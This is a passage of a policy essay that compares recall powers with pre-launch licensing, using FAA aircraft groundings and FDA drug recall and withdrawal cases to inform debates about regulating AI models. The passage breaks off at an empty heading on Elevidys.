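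Licensing has one clear advantage against disreputable domestic sellers. Selling without a licence is an offence from the first day, so officials can act without proving that the product is dangerous. Other businesses can also help enforce the rule. Carpenter and Ezell describe health insurance as a de facto regulator of the American drug market, since insurers generally pay only if patients use a recognised provider and a drug on the insurer's list. Under recall alone, a hospital or insurer can check whether the government has condemned a product, but it learns nothing from that check about a product nobody has examined.

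### Recall as an alternative to licensing

Some people want recall because they think it differs from approval. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made this case since 2023. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, argues that the United States does not need an AI licensing agency because NHTSA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission already have "broad oversight and recall authority". They add that AI has uses in every industry, so a single agency would either need expertise in all of them or duplicate the agencies that have it. They also expect the leading AI companies to shape the rules to suit themselves, and many formal assessments to be out of date before anyone finishes them, because developers update their systems weekly or even daily.

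Thierer wants new AI products to be "born free", with recall available when unforeseen problems appear. R Street's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) warns about assessments before launch by citing environmental reviews of major federal projects, which were once a few pages long and now run to more than 600 pages and take four and a half years on average. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, Thierer objects to treating innovations as "guilty until proven innocent", so R Street cares about the burden of proof as well as the timing.

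The existing powers have more gaps than this suggests. The FDA can request but not order the recall of most drugs, and none of the three agencies has a dedicated power over general-purpose models. R Street could answer that the danger lies in particular uses of AI, which the agencies can deal with. That answer is convincing for a faulty driving system, because NHTSA can have the car recalled, but less so for a model that helps people break into computer networks, because there is no defective car or medical device to recall.

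R Street has a harder problem if firms treat a recall power as an approval power. Its position depends on recall being strong enough to make licensing unnecessary, but a power that strong might also make firms wait for permission, which R Street wants to avoid.

A recall power can deter dangerous launches without making every firm ask permission first, if the recall standard is published and the regulator must prove that a product breaches it. R Street can welcome that kind of deterrence, but it can't defend a recall power with an unknown standard, and it has allies who agree. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* appeared after the June order, in a newsletter whose writers refer to the 2023 essay on licensing as their own. The article warns that continued unexplained use of export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models", which is a version of the argument about recall, and asks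 Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress complains of de facto licensing, and there is a similar complaint from the right. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from AEI, a generally business-friendly think tank, observes that companies are still "nominally free to release their models", but that this freedom increasingly depends on standards set in secret. Both complaints are about discretion and secrecy, so they are compatible with R Street's view that a more restrained recall power would be different.

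R Street's position therefore still supports a limited recall power with published standards and the burden of proof on the government. But such a power gives firms less reason to gather evidence before launch, and it does almost nothing about published weights. It also wouldn't entirely avoid the harm that *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* blames on the FDA, an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died while the agency delayed effective treatments. If a firm abandons a good product because it fears a recall, people go without that product too, and critics have no delayed application to point to.

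## How unsafe aircraft are taken out of service

An aviation authority can take a product out of use faster than almost any other regulator. The FAA can ban an aircraft type from flying in the United States within hours, and airlines must comply before they can contest the order. If fear of a recall controls what firms launch, that fear should be strong among aircraft makers. But they also need the FAA's approval at three separate stages, so it matters which powers the agency has used when something went wrong.

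### Three certificates

A type certificate approves a design, and the FAA can take years to issue one. In August 2026 it approved the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of Boeing's current short-haul jet, after "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). A production certificate approves a factory and its quality checks, and an attached record lists the models the maker may build there. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft is safe to operate.

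Much of the checking happens inside the manufacturer. A unit at Boeing acts on the FAA's behalf and can issue airworthiness certificates when the agency allows it.

The FAA can reconsider any of these approvals. *49 USC 44709*, a federal statute reproduced by OpenJurist, lets it reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer at any time. The agency may then amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it.

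### From a cracked part to a directive

Most unsafe conditions are discovered in service, when a mechanic finds a crack or a pilot reports a fault. Section 21.3 of the aviation regulations requires the holder of a type certificate to report certain failures to the FAA, including fires, brake failures and significant defects in an aircraft's main structure. The report is generally due within 24 hours of the holder determining that such a failure has occurred. The holder therefore has to analyse a failure before the duty applies, and if the analysis is wrong, the FAA may never learn of the failure.

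Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year under a wider reporting agreement, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half raise a potential safety issue, and 50 to 100 of those, or at most about one in twenty, lead to airworthiness directives.

The maker usually writes to the airlines before the FAA acts. It sends service letters for routine information, service bulletins for more serious matters, and "alert" service bulletins for urgent cases. Airlines can generally decline to follow any of these, but their engineers use the label to judge how worried they should be.

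Operators must comply with airworthiness directives. These can require inspections, operating limits and repairs, according to eCFR's *What actions do airworthiness directives require?* The FAA must find an unsafe condition before issuing a directive, but it does not have to show that anyone did anything wrong. An operator can propose another way of reaching the same level of safety, and the FAA sometimes permits a single flight to a repair base.

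The FAA normally publishes a draft directive and invites comments. In an emergency it skips this step and sends the order directly to owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it. One such order, in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), grounded 167 American cargo jets and related aircraft in November 2025. The agency acknowledged that it had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would cost.

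A directive binds the operator, not the manufacturer, so the operator normally pays for the fix unless a warranty covers it or the manufacturer agrees to contribute. Lost flying can cost much more than parts. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that FedEx expected that same grounding to cost it up to $175 million.

A maker that has stopped building an aircraft has no sales of that type left to lose in a recall, and most of the cost falls on airlines that had no part in the design. The recall argument, however, depends on a recall hurting the firm that decided to launch.

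Other countries have similar powers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus designs and issues directives when evidence shows that an aircraft may be unsafe without them. Other authorities usually follow the one that certified the design, but they can act alone, and any country can close its airspace to an aircraft type it distrusts.

### Suspending a certificate

The FAA can also suspend the certificate itself. In an ordinary case, it first notifies the holder. According to the eCFR, the holder can then answer the charges in writing, ask to meet an agency lawyer, or request a formal order that it can appeal. Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that also investigates accidents. The holder has 20 days to file, and NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains that a timely appeal postpones the order until a judge or the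 board decides.

An emergency order takes effect at once. The holder must surrender the certificate and has 10 days to appeal, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The holder can also ask the board, within 48 hours, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to answer that question and 60 days to finish the appeal. Either side can then go to court, though FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 44709* shows that judges must accept the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

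A directive is a rule for everyone who flies the type, so challenges to it go directly to a federal appeals court instead of the board. The aircraft stay grounded during a challenge unless the court suspends the directive.

Finally, section 46105 of the same code lets the FAA issue whatever immediate order a safety emergency requires, with or without notice. The agency used this power to ground the 737 MAX. It can rely on orders partly because it licenses the airlines that fly the aircraft, whereas the FDA has no such authority over patients.

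### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

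The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7, a day after Boeing had sent airlines similar advice. It gave operators three days to add to the flight manual instructions for handling repeated nose-down commands. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to the software, and the aircraft stayed in service.

In December the agency's engineers estimated that if nobody corrected the fault, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year life, or roughly one every three years. The public learned of this a year later, when a House committee released the analysis.

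The estimate of 15 crashes assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 had entered service by early 2019. If we spread the crashes evenly over all the aircraft and years it covered, 400 aircraft flying for eight months would have about a 2 per cent chance of a crash. This calculation is cruder than the FAA's method, but it suggests why officials who expected new software within months might have thought they could leave the aircraft in service until then.

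They were wrong about the risk. On March 10, 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to KUOW's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

China grounded its Boeing 737 MAX fleet on March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, although its airlines flew more of the aircraft than American airlines did. The European Union followed on March 12. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on the morning of March 13, and the FAA did so by emergency order that afternoon, citing refined satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site that suggested the accident was similar to the Lion Air crash of October 2018.

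The authorities disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes before it grounded the aircraft. China and the European Union considered two similar crashes of a new type reason enough to stop flights until someone explained them. The FAA's approach has some merit, since an agency that grounds aircraft on suspicion will sometimes strand passengers needlessly. But the FAA had much more than suspicion in this case, because the aircraft had already crashed once from a known fault that Boeing had not yet fixed.

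Once the order was in force, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could fly again, which took 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, airlines had to reroute some wiring, and pilots needed new simulator training. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, and American Airlines resumed passenger flights at the end of December. A grounding thus creates an approval stage for a product already on the market, although the regulator must first justify the grounding.

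Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for most of the first year of its grounding, apparently expecting the aircraft to return to service quickly. By the time it halted production in January 2020, Boeing had about 400 finished aircraft that it could not deliver and had set aside more than $8 billion to compensate customers.

Before launch, Boeing was preoccupied with getting the FAA to agree that existing 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, although with so much at stake, fear of a later grounding should have made it extremely careful. A simulator requirement would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS.

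The loss from recalling the MAX was enormous, but the people making the decisions seem to have put the probability of a recall close to zero. Approval did influence their behaviour, though partly by giving them a reason to conceal information. The case therefore reflects poorly on approval as well as recall. Approval works only as well as the information the regulator gets, and the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff.

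### Control over new aircraft

In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs and had its own inspectors issue them. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults.

Boeing took years to recover this authority. From September 2025, the company and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Officials found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and the FAA (2026) returned the authority to Boeing in full for both aircraft types on July 20, 2026. FAA inspectors still audit the factories.

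On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, so most were soon flying again. But the accident was caused by missing bolts, which suggested a problem at the factory that inspecting those 171 aircraft could not fix.

The FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. It rose to 42 in October 2025. The trade site AviationPros reported that Boeing completed another FAA review in May 2026, which cleared the way for 47.

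By late 2026, slow wing production as well as the FAA's limit was holding down Boeing's 737 MAX output. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that output was taking longer than planned to settle at 47 a month. The company was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, with help from a new assembly line in Everett, Washington. On November 23, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line.

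The cap put much more pressure on Boeing than a fine would have. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in penalties for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025), which is far less than the price of one aircraft. Raising production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 adds 108 a year, and Boeing already had buyers for them. "Demand is not our issue", the head of its commercial aircraft business told reporters in July 2026.

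This episode counts against the claim that recall power can substitute for approval power. The FAA had just shown that it could ground the MAX 9 overnight, but when it wanted to change how Boeing built its next aircraft, it used its control over production and certification. A regulator with only a recall power could not have refused a production increase, and would have had to threaten to ground aircraft that were probably safe.

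### The DC-10

The FAA had also hesitated in June 1972, after a cargo door blew off a DC-10, a large three-engined jet built by McDonnell Douglas, over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots managed to land. FAA staff prepared a directive on the door, but the head of the agency instead agreed to let the manufacturer handle the problem through service bulletins. In March 1974 the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 failed in the same way near Paris, and 346 people died. That aircraft had received only part of the manufacturer's fix.

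The FAA was quicker in 1979. On May 25 an engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, tore off an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people. Inspectors then found damaged pylons on other DC-10s. On June 5 a federal judge ordered the FAA to ground the DC-10, and the next day the agency suspended the plane's type certificate.

The worldwide grounding covered 274 aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators traced the damage on the crashed aircraft to maintenance workers who had used a forklift to refit the engine. This finding made it easier to return the type to service, because airlines could change their maintenance procedures and inspect for existing damage. The FAA restored the certificate on July 13.

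The episode also showed the limits of the FAA's authority. Some European governments let their own DC-10s fly again before the FAA did, and the FAA barred those aircraft from the United States. In 1981 an American appeals court held that the ban broke international agreements.

### The MD-11

The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10. On November 4, 2025, an MD-11 operated by the parcel carrier UPS lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died.

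The warning signs went back 23 years, to 2002, when an operator told Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, that a bearing in the engine mount had broken. Two metal lugs hold this bearing, and the load on them can change if its outer ring splits. In 2007 a repair company found a split ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights.

Boeing's safety board concluded that the 2007 case was "not a safety issue" because the second lug would hold if one failed. The company redesigned the bearing and wrote to operators in 2008, but it used a service letter instead of a bulletin and did not mention the cracked lug. UPS read the letter and decided it did not need to act.

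Boeing updated the letter in 2011 after more failures. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, Boeing told operators that a broken bearing would not endanger flight and recommended the redesigned part only when a bearing needed replacing. Operators could still fit the old design. UPS again took no action. A former federal investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer that McDonnell Douglas had treated such failures as a flight-safety matter in a 1980 bulletin.

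Investigators later found ten earlier bearing failures. Operators or repairers had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither. The FAA never issued a directive requiring airlines to replace the bearing, and in 2014 it approved Boeing's request to delay the first specialised inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. An FAA adviser told the NTSB that the agency's assessment might well have been different if it had known about the cracked lug in 2007.

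Soon after the crash, Boeing recommended that operators stop flying the MD-11, and they did. Broderick notes in *FAA Orders Immediate Inspections Of MD-11 Engine Pylons* that the FAA's order of November 8 made this voluntary grounding compulsory. Six days later, the agency extended the order to the DC-10 and a converted version of it, which have similar pylons.

UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s, found split rings on three, and retired the whole fleet. The FAA approved a repair and inspection procedure in May 2026, Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports, and FedEx began flying the type again that month. Operators must fit the redesigned bearing and inspect the mount more often. About two months after resuming flights, FedEx had four aircraft back in service and expected the other 25 before the year-end busy season, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx*.

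### The Airbus A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude over Florida, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. EASA (2026) attributes this weakness to a software update.

On November 28, Airbus asked airlines to act immediately and said an EASA emergency directive would follow. EASA issued the directive that day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that the directive took effect on November 29 and barred affected aircraft from flying again until they had sound computers.

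The order covered around 6,000 aircraft, many times the number in the MAX grounding. Airbus (2025) reported that airlines had completed the work on all but about a hundred by December 1. Most aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. In 2026 EASA replaced the order with one that gave airlines other ways to comply.

An order that requires so little work is easy to issue and obey. That weekend would have gone very differently if each aircraft had needed a part that Airbus had not yet designed.

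### What moved the regulators

| Case | Aircraft affected | Time from accident or incident to ban | Time from ban to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | 274 worldwide | 12 days | 37 days |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | About 390 worldwide | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second | 20 months |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 171 | 1 day | 18 days until the FAA approved inspections |
| MD-11 and related types, 2025 | 167 in the United States | 4 days | 6 months for the first MD-11s |
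| A320, 2025 | About 6,000 worldwide | 29 days | 3 days for nearly all |

Regulators had the power to order aircraft out of service in all of these cases, so that power cannot explain why they acted within a day in one and after months in another. With the MD-11, the main obstacle was evidence, because the reports were scattered and Boeing had misjudged the most important one. With the DC-10's cargo door, the FAA had the evidence but preferred to leave the matter to the manufacturer. With the MAX, the FAA had its own alarming estimate but waited until there had been a second crash and other countries had acted.

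A manufacturer studying this record would expect a grounding order soon after a serious accident, but might reasonably doubt that warning signs alone would prompt one. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid designs likely to crash in their first years, but much less reason to worry about a bearing that might fail decades later, when the aircraft is out of production and other companies will bear most of the cost of a grounding.

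## How unsafe drugs are taken off the US market

The FDA usually has to leave a drug on sale while the manufacturer contests its removal, whereas the FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground while its operator contests the order. For most drugs, the FDA has no power to order a recall, and it can cancel an approval only after offering the company a hearing, which can take years. It therefore usually asks the company to remove the drug, and most companies agree. The cases in which a company refused show how much the FDA can do without the company's consent.

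### Recalls by request

Under Part 7 of the FDA's regulations, a company can start a recall at any time, or the FDA can formally request one. The agency reserves formal requests for urgent situations. It must first conclude that the product presents a risk of illness, injury or gross deception, that the company has not already begun a recall, and that the agency needs to act to protect the public.

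The difference between recalls a company starts itself and recalls FDA requests is smaller than it sounds. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* allows staff to raise a recall as an option in informal discussions. If officials tell a company that its product breaks the law, and the company recalls it before they formally ask, the recall still counts as the company's own.

The FDA then sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to health, as defined in the eCFR. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, as with bacteria in an injectable drug. In Class II, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. A Class III product is unlikely to hurt anyone.

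The company proposes whether the recall should extend only to wholesalers, to pharmacies as well, or all the way to patients. It also plans effectiveness checks, in which it contacts recipients of the product to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. Of the five levels of check, the strictest requires the company to contact every recipient, the fourth 2 per cent of them, and the fifth none. FDA staff carry out their own audit checks and decide when the recall is over.

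A requested recall counts as voluntary even if the company resisted it for months, so the proportion of voluntary recalls is almost useless as a measure of how willing companies are to recall drugs. The FDA gave a more useful description in its fiscal 2025 budget request, writing that the "great majority" of companies agree to recall a drug when asked, but that some refuse or delay extensively.

### Recalls by order

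Congress has given the FDA mandatory recall power one product at a time, often after a scandal, and the tests differ.

| Product | What the FDA must find before ordering a recall |
|---|---|
| Infant formula | The formula is adulterated or misbranded and presents a risk to human health |
| Medical devices | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies | A batch, lot or other quantity presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health |
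| Human tissue for transplant | Reasonable grounds to believe that it is contaminated, or that poor processing leaves a risk of infection |
| Tobacco products | A reasonable probability that a defect not ordinarily found in tobacco products would cause serious harm or death |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Cosmetics | A reasonable probability that the product is adulterated or misbranded and would cause serious harm or death |

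Congress added most other food in 2011.

The FDA's power to order recalls of controlled substances dates from the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a law on the opioid crisis. The agency first gives the company a chance to consult, then orders everyone in the supply chain to stop distributing the drug. It must offer an informal hearing within 10 days, after which it can cancel the order, continue it, or expand it into a recall. It may not order a recall if removing the drug would endanger patients more than leaving it in use.

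These rules give the FDA more power to recall some drugs than others, for reasons unrelated to the danger to patients. The agency can order a company to recall a contaminated opioid painkiller, but it can only ask for the recall of a blood-pressure tablet with the same contamination. If two drugs treat the same disease, the FDA may be able to order the recall of one grown in living cells but not of one made by ordinary chemistry.

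### When a company refuses

The FDA's quickest option is to warn the public, which it can do without going to court. Pharmacies and supermarkets often pull the drug from their shelves in response. But no one is legally required to act on a warning, and patients who miss it may keep taking the drug.

If the drug comes from abroad, the FDA can put the manufacturer on an import alert. Inspectors can then stop its shipments at the border without examining each one, and the importer has to show that the goods are acceptable. An import alert doesn't affect stock already in the country, but FDA inspectors can hold suspect drugs they find there for up to 30 days.

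To go further, the agency generally needs the Justice Department and a federal judge. In a seizure, US marshals take possession of the goods named in a court complaint. An injunction can stop a company from making or selling a drug, and some injunctions have also required recalls. Both remedies work better while the drug is in a few warehouses than after it has reached thousands of homes.

The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main grounds are that new evidence shows the drug is unsafe or leaves its safety unproven, that there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or that the application contained an untrue statement of material fact. The FDA publishes its reasons and offers the company a hearing. To get one, the company must show that there is a real factual dispute, and the commissioner decides whether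 to hold the hearing.

In routine withdrawals, pharmacies may keep dispensing their stock until it runs out or expires. PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls 16 Unused Generic Drug Approvals* (2026) describes a batch of withdrawals that companies requested because they no longer sold the drugs.

Section 505(e) also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend a drug's approval immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if the drug presents an "imminent hazard" to public health. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. A Secretary has used this emergency power against only one drug, the diabetes treatment phenformin, in 1977. Phenformin could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, but doctors still had about three months to move patients to other treatments.

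The fastest power over approved drugs that resembles a grounding order belongs to a politician outside the agency. No one has used it for almost half a century, so a company deciding whether to launch a drug has little reason to fear it.

### Bad batches

Most recalls concern drugs that are safe as designed but badly made. In August 2026, for example, Fresenius Kabi recalled vials of its arthritis drug Tyenne after finding glass particles in them (Craven, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). Tyenne's approval was never in question, and the company only had to retrieve the faulty vials and sell better ones.

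Voluntary recall suits batch problems because the company can keep selling the drug, but someone has to notice the fault first. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that until late 2026 the FDA tested only periodic samples of drugs on the market. Generic drugs make up about 90 per cent of American prescriptions, and a manufacturer that cut corners on them could reasonably expect to escape detection. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more.

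A 2023 outbreak linked to imported eye drops shows how slowly a recall request can work. American health officials traced the drug-resistant infections to artificial tears made by Global Pharma Healthcare, an Indian company. The FDA put the company on import alert on January 20. That stopped new bottles from entering the country, but patients kept using those they had until the company announced a recall on February 2. Officials eventually counted 81 infected patients in 18 states. Four died, and others lost their sight.

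The second episode began on October 25, when the FDA recommended that another Indian manufacturer, Kilitch Healthcare, recall its eye drops because inspectors had found bacteria in critical parts of its factory. Two days later the agency warned the public, and large retailers began removing the drops. Kilitch announced its recall on November 15, three weeks after the FDA recommended it.

Patrizia Cavazzoni, then director of the FDA's drug centre, told a House hearing in 2024 that the agency could not require a prompt recall of contaminated eye drops, and that the process had taken "quite a bit of time" while patients were being harmed. This account comes from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for domestic manufacturing. A recall order would have been faster in the second case. In the first, much of the harm came before anyone had identified the drops as the source,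 so a recall power would not have prevented it.

Hyland's teething tablets were homeopathic products for babies, and their label listed minute amounts of belladonna, a poisonous plant. The FDA warned parents against the tablets in September 2016, and the company soon stopped shipping them to American shops. In January 2017 the agency reported that its laboratory had found inconsistent amounts of belladonna, some far above what the label listed, and it contacted the manufacturer about a recall.

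The manufacturer would not agree to a recall. Brennan (2017), in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*, reports that the FDA had received more than 400 reports of problems in children, including seizures and deaths. Such reports do not prove the tablets were responsible, but they are a strong reason to remove the tablets from homes. The company recalled the tablets in April 2017, about eleven weeks after the FDA's findings and more than six months after its first warning.

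The FDA had never approved Hyland's tablets, because for decades it had let homeopathic products go on sale without review. It therefore had no approval to withdraw, and it could not order a recall either. A company in that position faces nothing like a licensing system, though it still has to consider lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Drugs with deeper problems

Sometimes a drug is too dangerous or doesn't work, even though every tablet was made correctly. Recalling a batch is then pointless, because the next batch will be the same. The company has to stop selling the drug, which it has much more reason to resist than a batch recall.

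The best-known example is Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999. By the spring of 2000 Merck had results from a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug might have protected the heart. The FDA could not then order a label change, and it negotiated with Merck until April 2002 before the label described the finding.

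On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide after a second trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for longer than 18 months than among those who took a placebo. Merck had told the FDA of the results only days earlier. A study led by an FDA scientist later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

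The voluntary system worked very quickly once Merck was convinced, but it had worked poorly for the four years before that. A mandatory recall power might not have shortened those four years, because the FDA itself did not conclude that Vioxx should come off the market. However, the agency had too little power even to settle the wording of a warning quickly. In 2007, Congress gave it the power to order label changes.

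In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then carries out a trial to confirm the benefit. In early 2019 the trial found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the agency held a hearing in October 2022 and cancelled the approval in April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for four years after the trial failed. A few months before the decision, Congress had shortened the procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval.

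#### The generic versions of Concerta

The slowest case concerns a generic copy of Concerta, a long-acting treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Kremers Urban began selling its version in August 2013, and the next month the FDA received complaints that it wore off too early in the day. In the agency's analysis, published in the Federal Register as *Kremers Urban Pharmaceuticals Inc.; Proposal To Withdraw Approval* (2016), the reported rate of treatment failure was 67 per 100,000 patient-years, compared with 7 for a generic identical to the brand.

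The FDA then re-examined how much of the drug reached patients' blood. To count as equivalent, a generic must deliver about as much as the brand, with the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between them falling within 80 to 125 per cent. The interval for the Kremers product ran from about 73 to 86 per cent between seven and twelve hours after a dose on an empty stomach.

On November 12, 2014, the FDA asked Kremers either to take its generic drug off the market voluntarily or to prove within six months that it was equivalent to Concerta. Kremers declined to withdraw the drug and in June 2015 submitted new studies, which failed to show equivalence when patients took it with food. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2016. It also proposed withdrawing Mallinckrodt's version, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Pushing Forward With Withdrawal Of Two Concerta Generics* (2016) reported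 that both companies seemed ready to fight.

Kremers' owner, Lannett, asked for a hearing. Its chief executive argued that keeping the drug on sale would "maintain an affordable alternative" for patients, Fox News reported. The FDA granted the hearing in August 2026, according to RAPS's *Recon*, a regulatory news briefing. That was almost ten years after the formal proposal and nearly twelve after officials first asked Kremers to withdraw the drug.

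The FDA had one fast remedy that required no hearing. On the day of its 2014 request, it changed the drug's rating in its public list of equivalent medicines, so pharmacists could generally no longer substitute the Kremers version for Concerta automatically. The change immediately hurt the company's sales, because generics depend heavily on substitution.

Mandatory recall power would probably not have helped. The active ingredient, methylphenidate, is a controlled substance, so the FDA has been able to order its recall since 2018. But the agency would have to find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and a tablet that wears off in the afternoon is unlikely to meet that test.

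The case also suggests that companies cannot always foresee a recall and adjust their launches, because the regulator may not yet have worked out the standard a product will have to meet. Kremers had tested its drug as the FDA's draft guidance recommended in 2012, but the agency revised that guidance in November 2014, six days before making its request.

#### Tavneos

Tavneos treats a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on a single large trial, and the drug company Amgen bought its maker, ChemoCentryx, the following year. In May 2025 an expert witness in a shareholder lawsuit revealed that the trial had originally failed to show that Tavneos was better than the standard treatment.

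The Federal Register (2026) sets out what the FDA thinks happened. The trial had 331 patients, and a committee that did not know who had received which treatment judged whether each was in lasting remission. After seeing the disappointing result, ChemoCentryx staff who knew the treatment assignments checked that changing the outcomes of five patients on Tavneos would make the result statistically significant. They then picked nine patients for the committee to judge again, and the committee changed all five outcomes. The company sent the FDA the new result without mentioning the old one.

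Amgen confirmed the main facts but maintains that the second judgement was proper and that the drug works. The FDA asked it to withdraw Tavneos on January 16, 2026 (pharmaphorum, *Amgen baulks at FDA request to withdraw Tavneos*), and the company refused twelve days later (BioSpace, *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*). In April, the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval. Amgen (2026) submitted its case for a hearing on July 23, arguing that patients have very few alternatives.

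The FDA had identified 76 cases of serious liver injury linked to Tavneos, including eight deaths, according to Reuters' *Amgen Seeks FDA Hearing, Files New Data to Prevent Tavneos Market Withdrawal*. The drug stays on the market unless Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its withdrawal. Global Genes, a patient organisation, explains that the commissioner decides whether to grant a hearing, presides over it and makes the final decision. Gardner (2026) reported in November, in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, that the agency would have to wait for a new nominee to fill the commissioner's post, although analysts expected little disruption.

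Tavneos is neither a biological product nor a controlled substance, so the FDA cannot order its recall. The agency can argue that the drug no longer has substantial evidence of benefit. It does not have to prove that Tavneos fails, so the company still carries much of the burden of proof it had before launch. Unlike before launch, however, the drug stays on sale until the dispute is settled.

Tavneos had sales of $459 million in 2025, or about $1.26 million a day. At that rate, the 176-day delay between Amgen's refusal and its July submission was worth about $220 million in sales. In the earlier worked example, the threat of a recall weakened as the firm's expected income before the order increased. A company that can keep selling a drug for years while it contests a withdrawal has much less to fear from launching a doubtful one, so the FDA relies more on refusing bad drugs at the start.

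European regulators began their own review of Tavneos shortly after the FDA's January request. In June they recommended revoking its authorisation, and the European Union did so in early August (Kansteiner 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). So the scientific question alone does not explain why the American process is slow.

#### A promise to withdraw

Officials can also be more willing to approve a drug when they know they could withdraw it later. In 2022 the FDA was considering a treatment from Amylyx for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The evidence was thin, but Billy Dunn, the official in charge of neurological drugs, pointed out that the agency could withdraw the approval if later results were bad. The Pink Sheet noted that the agency seemed to have used this power infrequently and that the process could involve a long hearing.

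Amylyx, a small company, publicly promised to withdraw the drug voluntarily if its next trial failed, and the FDA approved it. The trial failed in March 2024, and Amylyx took the drug off the market within a month, whereas removing Makena through the legal process took years. Officials in this case used the prospect of removal as a reason to relax approval, which complicates the idea that a recall power can work as an approval power.

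### Elevidys

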